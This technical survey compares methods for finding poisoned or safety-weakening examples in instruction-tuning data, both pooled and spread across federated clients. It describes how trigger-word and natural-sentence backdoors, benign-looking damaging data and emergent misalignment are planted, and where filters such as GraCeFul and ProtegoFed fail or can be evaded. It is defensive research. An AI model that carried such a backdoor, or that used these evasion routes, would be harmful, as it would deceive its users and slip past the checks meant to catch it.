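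| Refusal | Write a message to trick my neighbour out of her bank password | Declines and explains how to spot such messages | Strengthens refusals |
| Groceries | How can I spend less on groceries? | A cheerful list of twelve tips | May weaken refusals |
| Odd word | Explain vlim why bread dough rises | The yeast answer, then a line sending the reader to a link | Backdoor |
| Teapot | My silver teapot needs polishing. Why does bread dough rise? | The yeast answer, then the same link | Backdoor |

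Nobody planted the grocery pair, but an attacker would have to plant many examples of both the odd-word and teapot pairs for them to work. The questions would vary, but the trigger and link would stay the same.

### Classifiers, judges and ONION

A safety classifier such as MD-Judge can screen both training data and a model's answers. The defender runs each instruction and its response through the classifier and sorts the pairs by their probability of being unsafe. This takes one pass per example and doesn't require access to the model that will be trained. A general-purpose language model with a written scoring guide can do the same job. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to score pairs from 0 (suitable for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe).

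Either tool should flag a pair whose response contains the message to the neighbour. But Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* that the standard filters target clearly harmful content, and five of the six pairs contain nothing suspicious apart from a link in two of them. The most likely mistake is flagging the refusal pair, because its instruction is about a scam. Reddy and colleagues' judge removed 20% of their dataset overall, but 33% and 44% of two subsets made for safety training.

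In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, finds damaging examples in Dolly, a public set of ordinary instruction pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on the 1,000 examples that the classifier rated most unsafe, then gave the model harmful requests from a benchmark called DirectHarm4. The attack success rate was 82.50%, compared with 37.00% after training on 1,000 random examples and 12.75% before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the classifier identified some damaging examples. But training on the 1,000 examples it rated safest also raised the rate, to 66.75%, so a defender who kept only those would have done worse than one who chose at random. These figures are noisy, as the same random-selection test in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* gave 55.25%.

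ONION, a method from 2021, targets the odd-word pair. It relies on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. The program deletes one word at a time and gives each word $w_i$ in the text $x$ the score

$$s_i = \mathrm{PPL}(x) - \mathrm{PPL}(x \text{ without } w_i).$$

A program can score each word in a sentence by how much more fluent the sentence becomes when that word is deleted. Deleting "vlim" makes the sentence much more fluent, so the program removes it, but deleting "bread" doesn't, so that word stays. A text of $n$ words needs $n+1$ passes through a language model, one for the full text and one for each deletion, and the model can be small.

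The teapot pair gets through because every word in it fits. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested ONION on backdoored models, using it to clean users' prompts rather than to screen training data. When the triggers were nonsense words, ONION cut the attack success rate from 84.55% to 5.91% on one question-answering dataset, WebQA, but left it above 91% on three others. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the rate never fell below 92%. ONION also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 points, presumably because it deletes names and other rare words needed to answer them.

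### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

The grocery pair illustrates how benign examples can weaken safety training without an attacker, a problem Li and colleagues reported in their survey. A small part of the data seems to cause most of the weakening. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which He, Xia and Henderson fine-tuned a model on 100 benign examples, chosen because their effect on the model resembled that of harmful ones. The attack success rate rose above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

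Zhang and colleagues compared the internal activations of Llama 3-8B before and after benign fine-tuning. They found one direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and another that separates complying from refusing. In the middle layers the two are almost at right angles, which means that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts were still easy to tell from harmless ones, but their activations had moved toward compliance, which suggests that the model could still recognise harm but had become more inclined to comply.

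Researchers agree less about what the damaging examples look like. Li, Li and colleagues examined the 1,000 examples in Alpaca, another public instruction set, that their method ranked as most damaging to each of three models. Between 52% and 87% were point-by-point answers, compared with 28% in the whole dataset, and they averaged about 350 tokens, compared with 138. The researchers guess that models normally refuse in a short reply, and that training on long lists makes them lose that habit. In Dolly, Zhang and colleagues found that the riskiest examples were mostly brainstorming and open questions, while the safest were mostly classification and information extraction. By these accounts, the grocery pair looks more like a typical damaging example than the birth-year pair does.

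In *Follow the Gradient*, by contrast, the examples that the method removed were clearly shorter than the rest in six of eleven subsets. They included a greeting of "hi" answered with an offer of help. The method also removed arithmetic word problems and simple requests for a Python function more often than algebra or calculus. The methods differ on whether long or short answers are riskier, so a client can't rely on a rule about length or format.

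### Measuring movement toward compliance

LARF, the method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, scores each example by how similar a model's internal representation of it is to the model's representation of known harmful answers.

1. The defender collects harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse by mistake. The program strengthens and weakens each layer by 10% and 20%, and picks the layer where this changes the number of refusals most. In Llama 3 this was layer 13.
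2. The defender takes a set of harmful instructions and pairs each with a response that complies and one that refuses. The program averages the activations at the end of each kind of response, giving $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$.
3. Each training example, with activations $r_i$ at the same layer, gets the score

$$\cos(r_i, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r_i, r_{\text{safe}}).$$

4. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores.

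DataShield measures how far an example would shift the model from what it does already. From 100 harmful prompts, each with a complying and a refusing response, it computes a compliance direction $v$: the average activations on the complying responses minus the average on the refusals. It uses the layer where the two kinds of response differ most along $v$, relative to the variation within each kind. If $h(y')$ is the average activation over the response in the training data and $h(y)$ the average over the response the model would have given itself, the score, with $v$ scaled to length one, is

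$$\left(h(y') - h(y)\right)\cdot v.$$

Generating the model's own response to every instruction would be slow, so in practice the program replaces $h(y)$ with the activations at the last token of the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these activations measure 0.5 along $v$ for every prompt. Each pair's score is then its response's measurement minus 0.5. If the list of grocery tips measures 2.3, the birth-year answer 0.7, and the refusal −1.5, their pairs score 1.8, 0.2, and −2.0. DataShield would remove the grocery pair first and keep the refusal.

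Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the 20% with the highest scores and fine-tuned on the rest. The table gives the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 as a percentage.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 examples | After LARF | After DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 15.00 | 14.25 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 62.50 | 60.00 |
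| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 39.50 | 32.50 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 50.25 | 47.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 34.75 | 26.75 |
| Qwen 2.5, Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 52.25 | 51.25 |

Both methods help in every row, but with Dolly the filtered model still complies with about half or more of the harmful requests. Either the damaging examples make up more than a fifth of Dolly, or the damage doesn't come only from the examples that these scores pick out. The table has no row for removing 20% at random, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from training on less data.

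Li, Li and colleagues did include random removal when they filtered narrower datasets, and the gains were smaller. On coding data, LARF lowered Llama 3's rate from 28.00% to 22.00%. On mathematics data, it changed the rate by less than one point for each of the three models. Task performance barely changed.

Both methods need little compute because they only run the model forward. For 10,000 examples on one GPU, Zhang and colleagues report 10 minutes for LARF and 30 for DataShield, compared with 3.5 and 6.5 hours for two older gradient methods. SEAL, which trains a separate model to rank the data, took 40 hours on two GPUs. Their accuracy figures for the three slower methods are less trustworthy than the timings. For Llama 3, the table gives identical results for training on the 1,000 examples SEAL ranked riskiest and on the 1,000 it ranked safest, which is almost certainly a mistake.

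LARF and DataShield are unlikely to find a backdoor, though neither set of experiments included triggers. The teapot pair is a normal answer followed by a link, and training on it doesn't obviously make the model more willing to help with a scam, so both methods would probably score it much like the yeast pair.

### Ranking examples by gradient

The gradient of an example describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of training example $i$, and $g_z$ the gradient of a known unsafe response $z$. One small training step on example $i$, of size $\eta$, changes the loss on $z$ by approximately

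$$-\eta\, g_i \cdot g_z .$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the loss on $z$ falls, so the unsafe response becomes more likely. This can happen even when the two texts have nothing in common.

Full gradients are hard to work with because each has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Reddy and colleagues compute gradients only for the last four blocks of layers, use random projection to reduce each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix, and store a 64-number approximation of that matrix. They also compute the gradients on a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, regardless of which model they plan to train afterwards.

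They applied the method to Tulu 3, a public instruction-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They took 43,469 unsafe responses from the SafeRLHF dataset and grouped them into clusters. Computing the gradients for Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples most similar to their nearest unsafe cluster, roughly 188,000, and trained four models on the rest.

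For comparison, they trained the same models on the full dataset and on versions missing a random 20%, the 20% the judge rated worst, or the 20% selected by He and colleagues' gradient method. They tested safety with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

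| Model trained | Full dataset | Random removal | Judge | Older gradient method | New gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

Random removal didn't help the three small models, so their drop of 7 to 11 points comes from the method's choice of examples. On the largest model, random removal accounts for two points of the 4.7-point drop. Against a second attack, which leads the model toward a harmful answer over several turns of conversation, the new method was again the best in every case, but by smaller margins. Scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge mostly held up.

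The judge and gradient filtering are closer in performance than the table suggests. Reddy and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.2 1B with other removal rates. At 10% removal, the attack succeeded 35.0% of the time after the judge's filtering and 33.7% after gradient filtering, a gap within the variation between runs. At 20%, the attack's success rate rose to 39.0% with the judge and fell to 30.3% with gradient filtering. At 40%, both methods did worse than no filtering. The judge seems to have run out of damaging examples sooner than the gradient method and begun removing useful ones. Its scoring guide also covered mild profanity and financial advice without disclaimers, so a guide written to detect easy compliance might have done better.

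Gradient filtering also removed refusals. It dropped about 40% of each of the two safety-training subsets, twice its overall rate. One dropped example was a one-line refusal of a request about illegal pornography. The models became safer anyway, but a hospital with only a few dozen refusals in its data should count how many remain after filtering.

Emergent misalignment is a harder case, in which a model trained on code with security flaws starts giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Each training example is a normal coding request answered with insecure code. A security scanner might detect the flaws, but a safety classifier is unlikely to flag the examples.

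Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matching secure ones with those of harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned. They measured how often a random insecure example was more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 86.5% for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model. When they computed the gradients with the original models, before any training on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so a client screening the data in advance would have learned almost nothing. The gradients became informative only once a model had been damaged, so they are useful for tracing a cause afterwards but not for prevention.

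### Clustering examples to find backdoors

A backdoor leaves a different kind of evidence, because its poisoned examples resemble each other. CUBE, a method from 2022, detects this resemblance using a model's hidden states. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the last hidden state for each example, clusters these states by density, and keeps only the examples in the main cluster. If the clean data form several clusters, as a mixture of topics easily can, CUBE discards some clean examples too.

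GraCeFul, which Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, clusters gradients and needs no training run beforehand. It has five steps:

1. For each example separately, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output layer, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B this matrix has 32,000 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns.
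2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid of numbers as a sum of waves, from smooth to rapidly varying.
3. Keep the smoothest eighth in each dimension, or 1/64 of the total.
4. Compress what remains to 32 numbers per example.
5. Split the examples into two clusters by the angles between these lists of numbers, and discard the smaller cluster.

For example, the transform turns the sequence (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0), with everything in the smoothest wave. It turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into approximately (0, 0.77, 0, 1.85), mostly in the fastest wave. Keeping only the first two values preserves all of the flat sequence's sum of squares but only 15% of the alternating sequence's.

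Wu and colleagues chose low frequencies because of how backdoors differ from ordinary knowledge. A model can be treated as a function from inputs to outputs, where frequency describes how fast the output changes as the input changes. Different questions need different answers, so the function has to vary from one question to the next. A backdoor instead maps every question that contains the trigger to the same output, so across those inputs the function is constant and has only the lowest frequency. Wu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which models learned such many-to-one mappings faster than ordinary ones. Because gradients drive learning, they expected the gradients to differ too.

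Their plots show two well-separated groups, but the frequency argument may not explain the separation. The transform in step 2 runs across the rows and columns of a matrix, whose order has little to do with how similar two questions are. The transform also preserves the angle between any two gradients, so only what steps 3 and 4 discard can change the clusters.

A formula in *GradSentry* suggests a simpler cause. The gradient of the output layer is

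$$G = \sum_{t} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^{\top},$$

where, at position $t$, $p_t$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to each token, $e_{y_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the hidden state. Every token in a response therefore leaves a strong mark in its own row of $G$. The odd-word and teapot pairs all end with the same link, so they leave marks in the same rows, whatever the question was about.

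The table gives results for nonsense-word triggers when a tenth of the examples were poisoned. The false positive rates are calculated from the recall and F1 scores that Wu and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Examples | CUBE recall | CUBE false positive rate | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 3,401 | 100% | 22% | 87% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA | 5,000 | 100% | 35% | 100% | 0% |
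| NQ | 5,000 | 100% | 10% | 99% | 0% |
| CoQA | 5,000 | 100% | 44% | 100% | 0% |

CUBE found every poisoned example but discarded up to 44% of the clean ones, while GraCeFul discarded almost no clean examples. GraCeFul missed 43 poisoned examples in WebQA, but the attack success rate after training on the filtered data was zero, presumably because too few remained for the model to learn the backdoor. On CoQA, screening took 40 minutes with GraCeFul and 114 minutes with CUBE, compared with about four hours for training.

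All these attacks used the same target, a fixed phrase with a link after the normal answer. If GraCeFul works by detecting shared wording, it should do worse when the poisoned responses have no phrase in common. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies this kind of poisoning. Every response to one task, such as writing short verses, mentions some member of a category that the attacker chose. The instruction contains no trigger, and different responses can name different members. A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests would also produce varied responses. When hundreds of responses end with the same link, a client could find them by counting repeated phrases, which takes almost no computation. Neither Wu and colleagues nor the GradSentry researchers compared their methods with such a count.

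GraCeFul also always splits the data into two clusters, even if none of it is poisoned. GradSentry reports that on datasets with no poison, GraCeFul kept 96% of the examples in FreebaseQA but only 52% in WebQA. Because GraCeFul discards the smaller cluster, it removes the clean data if more than half of the examples are poisoned.

GradSentry avoids both problems by scoring each example separately. It takes a block of the same gradient matrix and computes its 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its main directions. With $p_j$ as each value's share of the total, the score is

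$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j .$$

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all sixteen are equal. Poisoned examples scored higher, which the researchers attribute to their having to teach both the normal answer and the backdoor. The program sets the threshold at the dip between the two groups of scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all sixteen tests, took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, and kept its full recall when between 1% and 90% of the data were poisoned. On clean datasets it kept 97% of the examples on average. It did worst on WebQA, where it wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean examples.

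These results may only show that GradSentry detects long responses. The gradient is a sum with one term per token, so if the loss covers only the response, a three-token answer can produce at most three singular values above zero. Its score can't exceed $\log 3/\log 16$, or about 0.40. Clean answers in question-answering datasets are often just a name or a date, and adding a sentence with a link makes them several times longer. The researchers tried to evade their own method by adding normal text to the poisoned examples, and it still caught them all, but the added text made the examples longer, so this test doesn't rule out length as the cause. If length is the cause, GradSentry would also flag the grocery pair and much of any ordinary instruction dataset, where answers run to a hundred tokens or more. Testing it on long clean answers would show whether it does.

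### What each method needs

The last column of this table is a judgement from the published tests, since nobody has run the methods on these six pairs.

| Method | What it needs besides the data | Compares examples with each other | Pairs it would probably flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier or judge | A second model | No | None, or the refusal by mistake |
| ONION | A small language model | No | Odd word |
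| LARF | Activations of a safety-trained model, harmful prompts with both kinds of response, and prompts that it wrongly refuses | Only to set the cut-off | Groceries |
| DataShield | Activations of a safety-trained model and about 100 harmful prompts with both kinds of response | Only to set the cut-off | Groceries |
| Gradient similarity | Gradients from a small model and a large set of unsafe responses | Only to set the cut-off | Groceries or yeast |
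| CUBE | A model trained on the suspect data, many examples and a clean majority | Yes | Odd word, teapot and many clean pairs |
| GraCeFul | Gradients of the output layer, many examples and a clean majority | Yes | Odd word and teapot |
| GradSentry | Gradients of the output layer | Only to set the cut-off | Odd word, teapot and possibly groceries |

A federation can easily meet some of these needs. Every client already has the full model, so it can compute activations and gradients, and the server can send all clients the same reference set or classifier. The output layer stays frozen during adapter training, but a client can still compute its gradient and shouldn't substitute an adapter's. When Wu and colleagues used the first layer's adapter, nonsense-word backdoors survived with a 99% success rate, although the last layer's adapter worked as well as the output layer.

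Cut-offs are harder to carry over to federated training. LARF, DataShield and gradient similarity were all tested by removing a fixed 20% of one large dataset. If every client removes the 20% of its own data that looks most suspicious, a client with clean data loses a fifth of its good examples, while a client whose data are mostly poisoned keeps most of the poisoned examples. Clustering is affected more, because each client has fewer examples to cluster and may not have a clean majority. When Zhao and colleagues divided WebQA among ten clients for ProtegoFed, GraCeFul's recall fell to between 47% and 79%.

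## Screening examples inside each client with shared summaries

A few per cent of poisoned examples in each client's data can put a backdoor into the shared model, even if every client is honest. All the updates then carry a little of the backdoor, so a server that compares them finds no client to exclude. Each client can read its own examples, but it may hold too few poisoned ones to recognise them as a group. One remedy is for clients to keep their examples private and share a small summary, such as an average, that helps each of them screen its own data.

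### How a little poison in every client adds up

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, measured how little poisoned data a backdoor attack needs. They divided question-answering data evenly among ten honest clients and trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 100 rounds. The triggers were either nonsense words or the ordinary word "Firstly". With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 92.79% and 99.51%. Less than 10% was enough for a rate above 85%, and 2% was enough for a rate above 70%. Accuracy on normal questions fell only slightly.

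The researchers attribute this to the effect of averaging. Poisoned examples at different clients all teach the same association, so they push the updates in roughly the same direction, and averaging preserves that push. Differences between the clients' ordinary data push in many directions and partly cancel. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the backdoor adds a push of length 1 to every update, and each client's own topics and style add a random push of length 5. In a single update, the ratio of the backdoor's squared length to the random push's is 1/25, or 0.04. Averaging ten updates leaves the backdoor's push at 1 but shrinks the random one to about 1.6, so the ratio rises to 0.4.

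Their backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) applies this idea to real updates. In each round they take the average update of the affected clients, meaning those with poisoned data, and subtract the average update of the clean clients. Scaled to length one, the difference is an estimate $\hat v$ of the backdoor direction. If $\Delta$ is the change in the shared model, then

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \text{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta)\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \text{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta)\rVert^2}.$$

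The numerator measures how far the shared model moved along the backdoor direction, and the denominator measures the rest of its movement, which is mostly normal learning. For example, a movement of 0.3 along $\hat v$ and 0.6 perpendicular to it gives $0.3^2/0.6^2 = 0.25$.

In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined slowly. Once the model has learned the backdoor, its loss on the triggered examples is small, so those examples hardly change the model and the affected clients' updates look like clean ones. A server that starts comparing updates late in training may therefore miss a backdoor the model has already learned.

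BSNR helps explain the attack but can't detect it, because calculating it requires knowing which clients hold poisoned data. If every client does, there is no clean average to subtract.

Zhao, Hu and Liu also varied the share of affected clients, with 10% of each affected client's data poisoned. When fewer than half the clients were affected, the attack success rate stayed near zero with either Krum or FreqFed, which clusters clients by frequency patterns in their updates. Krum did much better here than it had against unaligned data, probably because the even split made the clean clients' updates similar. Both defences failed once more than half the clients were affected.

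### What splitting the data does to a central filter

If the poison can't be detected from client updates, each client could screen its own examples with a filter designed for pooled data, such as GraCeFul, which clusters examples by their gradients. In the ten-client test on WebQA by Zhao and colleagues, each client had only about 340 examples, 34 of them poisoned. GraCeFul missed a larger share of the poisoned examples than it had on the pooled data and began to flag clean ones. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the reported recall and F1 scores.

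| Model and trigger | Recall | False positive rate | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, nonsense words | 49% | 35% | 99.80% | 86.27% |
| Llama, inserted sentence | 47% | 32% | 98.92% | 91.68% |
| Vicuna, nonsense words | 66% | 13% | 95.92% | 40.45% |
| Vicuna, inserted sentence | 79% | 5% | 91.24% | 22.00% |

Part of the problem is the small number of examples. GraCeFul uses the data it is given to determine how to compress the gradients, and it always splits the result into two clusters. With only 34 poisoned examples, the largest differences in a client's data may be between topics or between long and short answers, and the split then follows those differences instead of separating poisoned examples from clean ones. At one client, GraCeFul detected none of the poisoned examples, and at another it flagged many clean ones.

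But sample size doesn't fully explain the results. In a later test with 25 clients, GraCeFul found every poisoned example in FreebaseQA, even though each client had only 200 examples. CUBE found every poisoned example in the pooled datasets but none in the 16 tests where the data was divided evenly among clients. The researchers think the clients had too little data to train the model that CUBE needs.

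GraCeFul also fails when most of a client's data are poisoned. Because it discards the smaller cluster, the client would throw away its clean examples and train on the poisoned ones, and more data would not fix this.

A filter needs very high recall to be useful. On CoQA, with a biblical writing style as the trigger, GraCeFul found 84% of the poisoned examples across the 25 clients. The missed examples made up an estimated 2% of the remaining data, and the attack still succeeded 93.78% of the time.

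### How ProtegoFed shares a centroid

ProtegoFed lets clients correct their clustering by comparing it with what other clients found. It runs once, before the first round of training:

1. The server sends every client the same starting adapter. For each example, the client computes the gradient of one matrix, the $B$ matrix of an adapter in the model's last layer, and applies the same cosine transform as GraCeFul. In a 7-billion-parameter model this gives 16,384 numbers per example, compared with 131 million for the output layer.
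2. The client uses UMAP, a method that places similar examples near each other, to reduce these numbers to a two-dimensional map. It clusters the map in two ways, once into exactly two groups and once with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and decides how many there are. It keeps whichever result has the better-separated clusters. If neither separates the data well, it treats all its examples as clean.
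3. The client takes its largest cluster and averages the original 16,384 numbers over the examples in it. This average is the cluster's centroid, and the client sends it to the server.
4. The server clusters the centroids from all the clients in the same way, averages those in the largest group, and sends the resulting global centroid to every client.
5. Each client adds the global centroid to its data as if it were one more example and repeats the clustering. It keeps the cluster that contains the global centroid and discards the rest.

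In step 3, the client has to average the original numbers because each client's UMAP map has its own coordinates, and the server couldn't compare positions on different maps.

A toy case with three clients shows what sharing summaries adds. Each example has a single feature, which is close to 1 for clean examples and close to 9 for poisoned ones.

| Client | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Centroid sent | Kept without the server's help | Kept after step 5 |
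|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1.0 | 9 clean | 9 clean |
| B | 8 | 2 | 1.4 | 8 clean | 8 clean |
| C | 3 | 7 | 8.8 | 7 poisoned | 3 clean |

The server groups 1.0 with 1.4, leaves out 8.8, and returns a global centroid of 1.2. That value falls among client C's three clean examples, so C keeps those and discards the seven poisoned ones. Without the correction, 7 of the 24 examples used for training would have been poisoned.

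The server gives each client equal weight, however many examples it holds. If client B were also mostly poisoned, two of the three centroids would be near 9, and so would the global centroid. Client A would then discard its nine clean examples and train on the poisoned one. The same would happen even if A held 10,000 clean examples and the other two clients held ten examples each.

The choice of matrix in step 1 also matters. On WebQA, recall was 100% with the last layer's $B$ matrix, 28% with the first layer's $B$ matrix, and 37% with the last layer's $A$ matrix. With that $A$ matrix, only about 8% of the flagged examples were poisoned, which is no better than picking at random, since 10% of the data were poisoned. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor result with $A$ to its random initial values. A simpler explanation is that $B$ starts at zero. The gradient of $A$ has $B$ as a factor,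 so before training that gradient is zero for every example and there is nothing to cluster.

### How well ProtegoFed works

In the main tests, Zhao and colleagues divided each of four question-answering datasets among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of every client's data. They used four kinds of trigger: nonsense words, an inserted sentence, words placed in two parts of the prompt at once, and the biblical style. The attacker's output was always the normal answer followed by a sentence with a link.

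ProtegoFed found every poisoned example in 14 of the 16 combinations, and the attack success rate was zero in all of them. The lowest recall was 92.00%, on WebQA with the two-part trigger. With nonsense words as the trigger on WebQA, the attack succeeded 98.08% of the time without a defence, 96.75% with Krum and 98.23% with FreqFed.

The table also includes the tests with other poison distributions and other models. A low F1 score with high recall means the method discarded many clean examples.

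| Test | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% poisoned at every client, 16 combinations | 92.00–100% | 82.71–100% |
| Poisoned share drawn at random from 0 to 40% for each client, 16 combinations | 98.29–100% | 81.87–100% |
| More uneven shares, up to 50% at a client, four datasets | 98.82–100% | 71.28–91.90% |
| More uneven shares, no upper limit, four datasets | 98.27–100% | 67.87–92.27% |
| Llama 3.2 1B on FreebaseQA | 94.80% | 67.96% |
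| Gemma 2 9B on FreebaseQA | 99.60% | 76.73% |

The server's correction makes the most difference when some clients' data is mostly poisoned. In the tests with no upper limit, recall was only about 50% without the correction. The weak results with Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 are harder to explain, since seven other models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, had F1 scores of at least 99.90%. With 10% of the data poisoned, as in the main tests, ProtegoFed wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean examples with Llama and about 7% with Gemma. Losing those examples didn't lower accuracy with either model.

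When no examples were poisoned, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by 0.58 to 0.90 percentage points. Screening took 12.43 seconds for the first clustering, 0.07 for the server's step and 0.39 for the final relabelling. Together these took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time, but each client had fewer than 150 examples. Every example needs its own gradient, so screening would take much longer for a client with a hundred thousand examples.

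ProtegoFed fails if most examples at every client are poisoned, because all the centroids then represent poisoned data. It can still work when most clients have a poisoned majority if the poison comes from different attackers. In one test, 40% of the clients had 10% of their data poisoned, and the other 60% had 70% poisoned. Half of the heavily poisoned clients had one trigger and output, and the other half had another. Recall was 98.76%, compared with 11.09% without the server's correction. The poisoned centroids presumably formed two groups of 30%, leaving the clean group as the largest. If a single attacker had supplied all the poison, the poisoned centroids would probably have formed the largest group.

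These tests varied how much poisoned data each client had, but the clients in each test all drew on one question-answering dataset, and nobody has tested ProtegoFed on clients with different subjects. In a real federation, one client might hold short answers about birth years and another long lists of grocery tips. Their clean centroids could be far apart, and the global centroid would describe only the larger group. A hospital with unusual but clean records might then discard good examples because they don't cluster with the global centroid.

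The poison was also unusually uniform, since every poisoned answer ended with the same sentence. When Zhao and colleagues paired one trigger with four different outputs, recall fell to 62.00% and F1 to 38.06%. They don't consider this a serious weakness, because the attack succeeded only 0.75% of the time even without a defence. But their success rate counts only exact matches with the expected output, so it may miss some bad behaviour. The result also doesn't show how ProtegoFed would handle unaligned examples, whose harmful responses have no sentence in common.

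### What a centroid reveals

Zhao and colleagues send centroids instead of gradients to protect privacy, noting that a centroid doesn't correspond to any real example. *Federated Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024) relies on the same argument. Its clients cluster the model's internal activations and send several centroids to the server, which uses them to choose representative training examples.

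An average can still reveal information about the records behind it, so the argument is weaker than it sounds. *Differentially Private Federated k-Means Clustering with Server-Side Data* (2025) notes the extreme case, where a cluster has only one member and its centroid is that member's record. ProtegoFed sends only the centroid of the largest cluster, which is unlikely to have a single member unless the client has very little data.

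A ProtegoFed centroid is also closer to a gradient than its name suggests. The cosine transform is linear, so averaging the transformed gradients $g_i$ of $m$ examples gives the same result as transforming their average:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{DCT}(g_i) = \text{DCT}\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\right).$$

Anyone can reverse the transform, so the server in effect receives the client's average gradient for one adapter matrix. *MineGrad* (2026) shows that a server can recover words from the adapter gradients that clients share, although recovery gets worse as texts get longer. Averaging over more examples also reduces the leak, but *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) found that moderate averaging doesn't eliminate it, even when the attacker has gradients from only part of the model.

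Some evidence also suggests that averages can be fairly safe to share. In *PROTEAN* (2025), a system for detecting attacks on computer networks, reconstruction attacks on shared class averages recovered only a general profile of each class. Attempts to turn averages back into images also failed in *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023), which attributes the failure to features containing much less private information than gradients do. Both results are more reassuring for methods that share averaged activations than for ProtegoFed.

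How often a client sends a centroid matters as well. *Breaking Privacy in Federated Clustering* (2025) recovered clients' private inputs exactly from centroids that they released repeatedly during clustering. A simple case shows how repetition leaks. If a client sends the average $c$ of $m$ examples, adds one example to the cluster and sends the new average $c'$, then the server can calculate the new example's features exactly:

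$$(m+1)\,c' - m\,c.$$

ProtegoFed avoids this by having each client send one centroid, only once. A federation that repeated the screening whenever clients collected new data would lose that protection unless the clients added random noise to each centroid. The noise would also make clean and poisoned centroids harder to tell apart, and Zhao and colleagues don't measure how much harder.

With plain federated averaging, a centroid probably reveals little more to the server, which already receives each client's update every round. Secure aggregation normally reveals nothing about individual clients to the server, so sharing centroids would leak new information. Encrypting the centroids the same way wouldn't work, because the server has to compare them with each other, not just add them up.

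The clients must also trust the server's reply. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes how a malicious server can use shared updates to generate examples resembling the clients' data, then use those examples to train a backdoor. In ProtegoFed, such a server could simply return a centroid that represents poisoned examples, and clients with poisoned data might then keep the poisoned examples and discard the clean ones.

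### Sharing only a cut-off

Clients can avoid sending any summary of their data if each example's score is meaningful without comparing it to others. In Du, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *FedDQC*, each client scores its pairs with the current shared model, and all clients apply the same cut-off. The score, called instruction-response alignment (IRA), measures how much easier the response $a$ is to predict when the model has the instruction $q$:

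$$\text{IRA}(q,a) = \mathcal{L}(a) - \mathcal{L}(a \mid q),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(a)$ is the loss on the response alone and $\mathcal{L}(a \mid q)$ is the loss when the instruction comes first. Suppose the sentences about yeast have a loss of 2.1 alone and 1.2 after the question about bread dough. Their score is 0.9. After a question about tax the same sentences might have a loss of 2.0, giving a score of 0.1, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove that pair.

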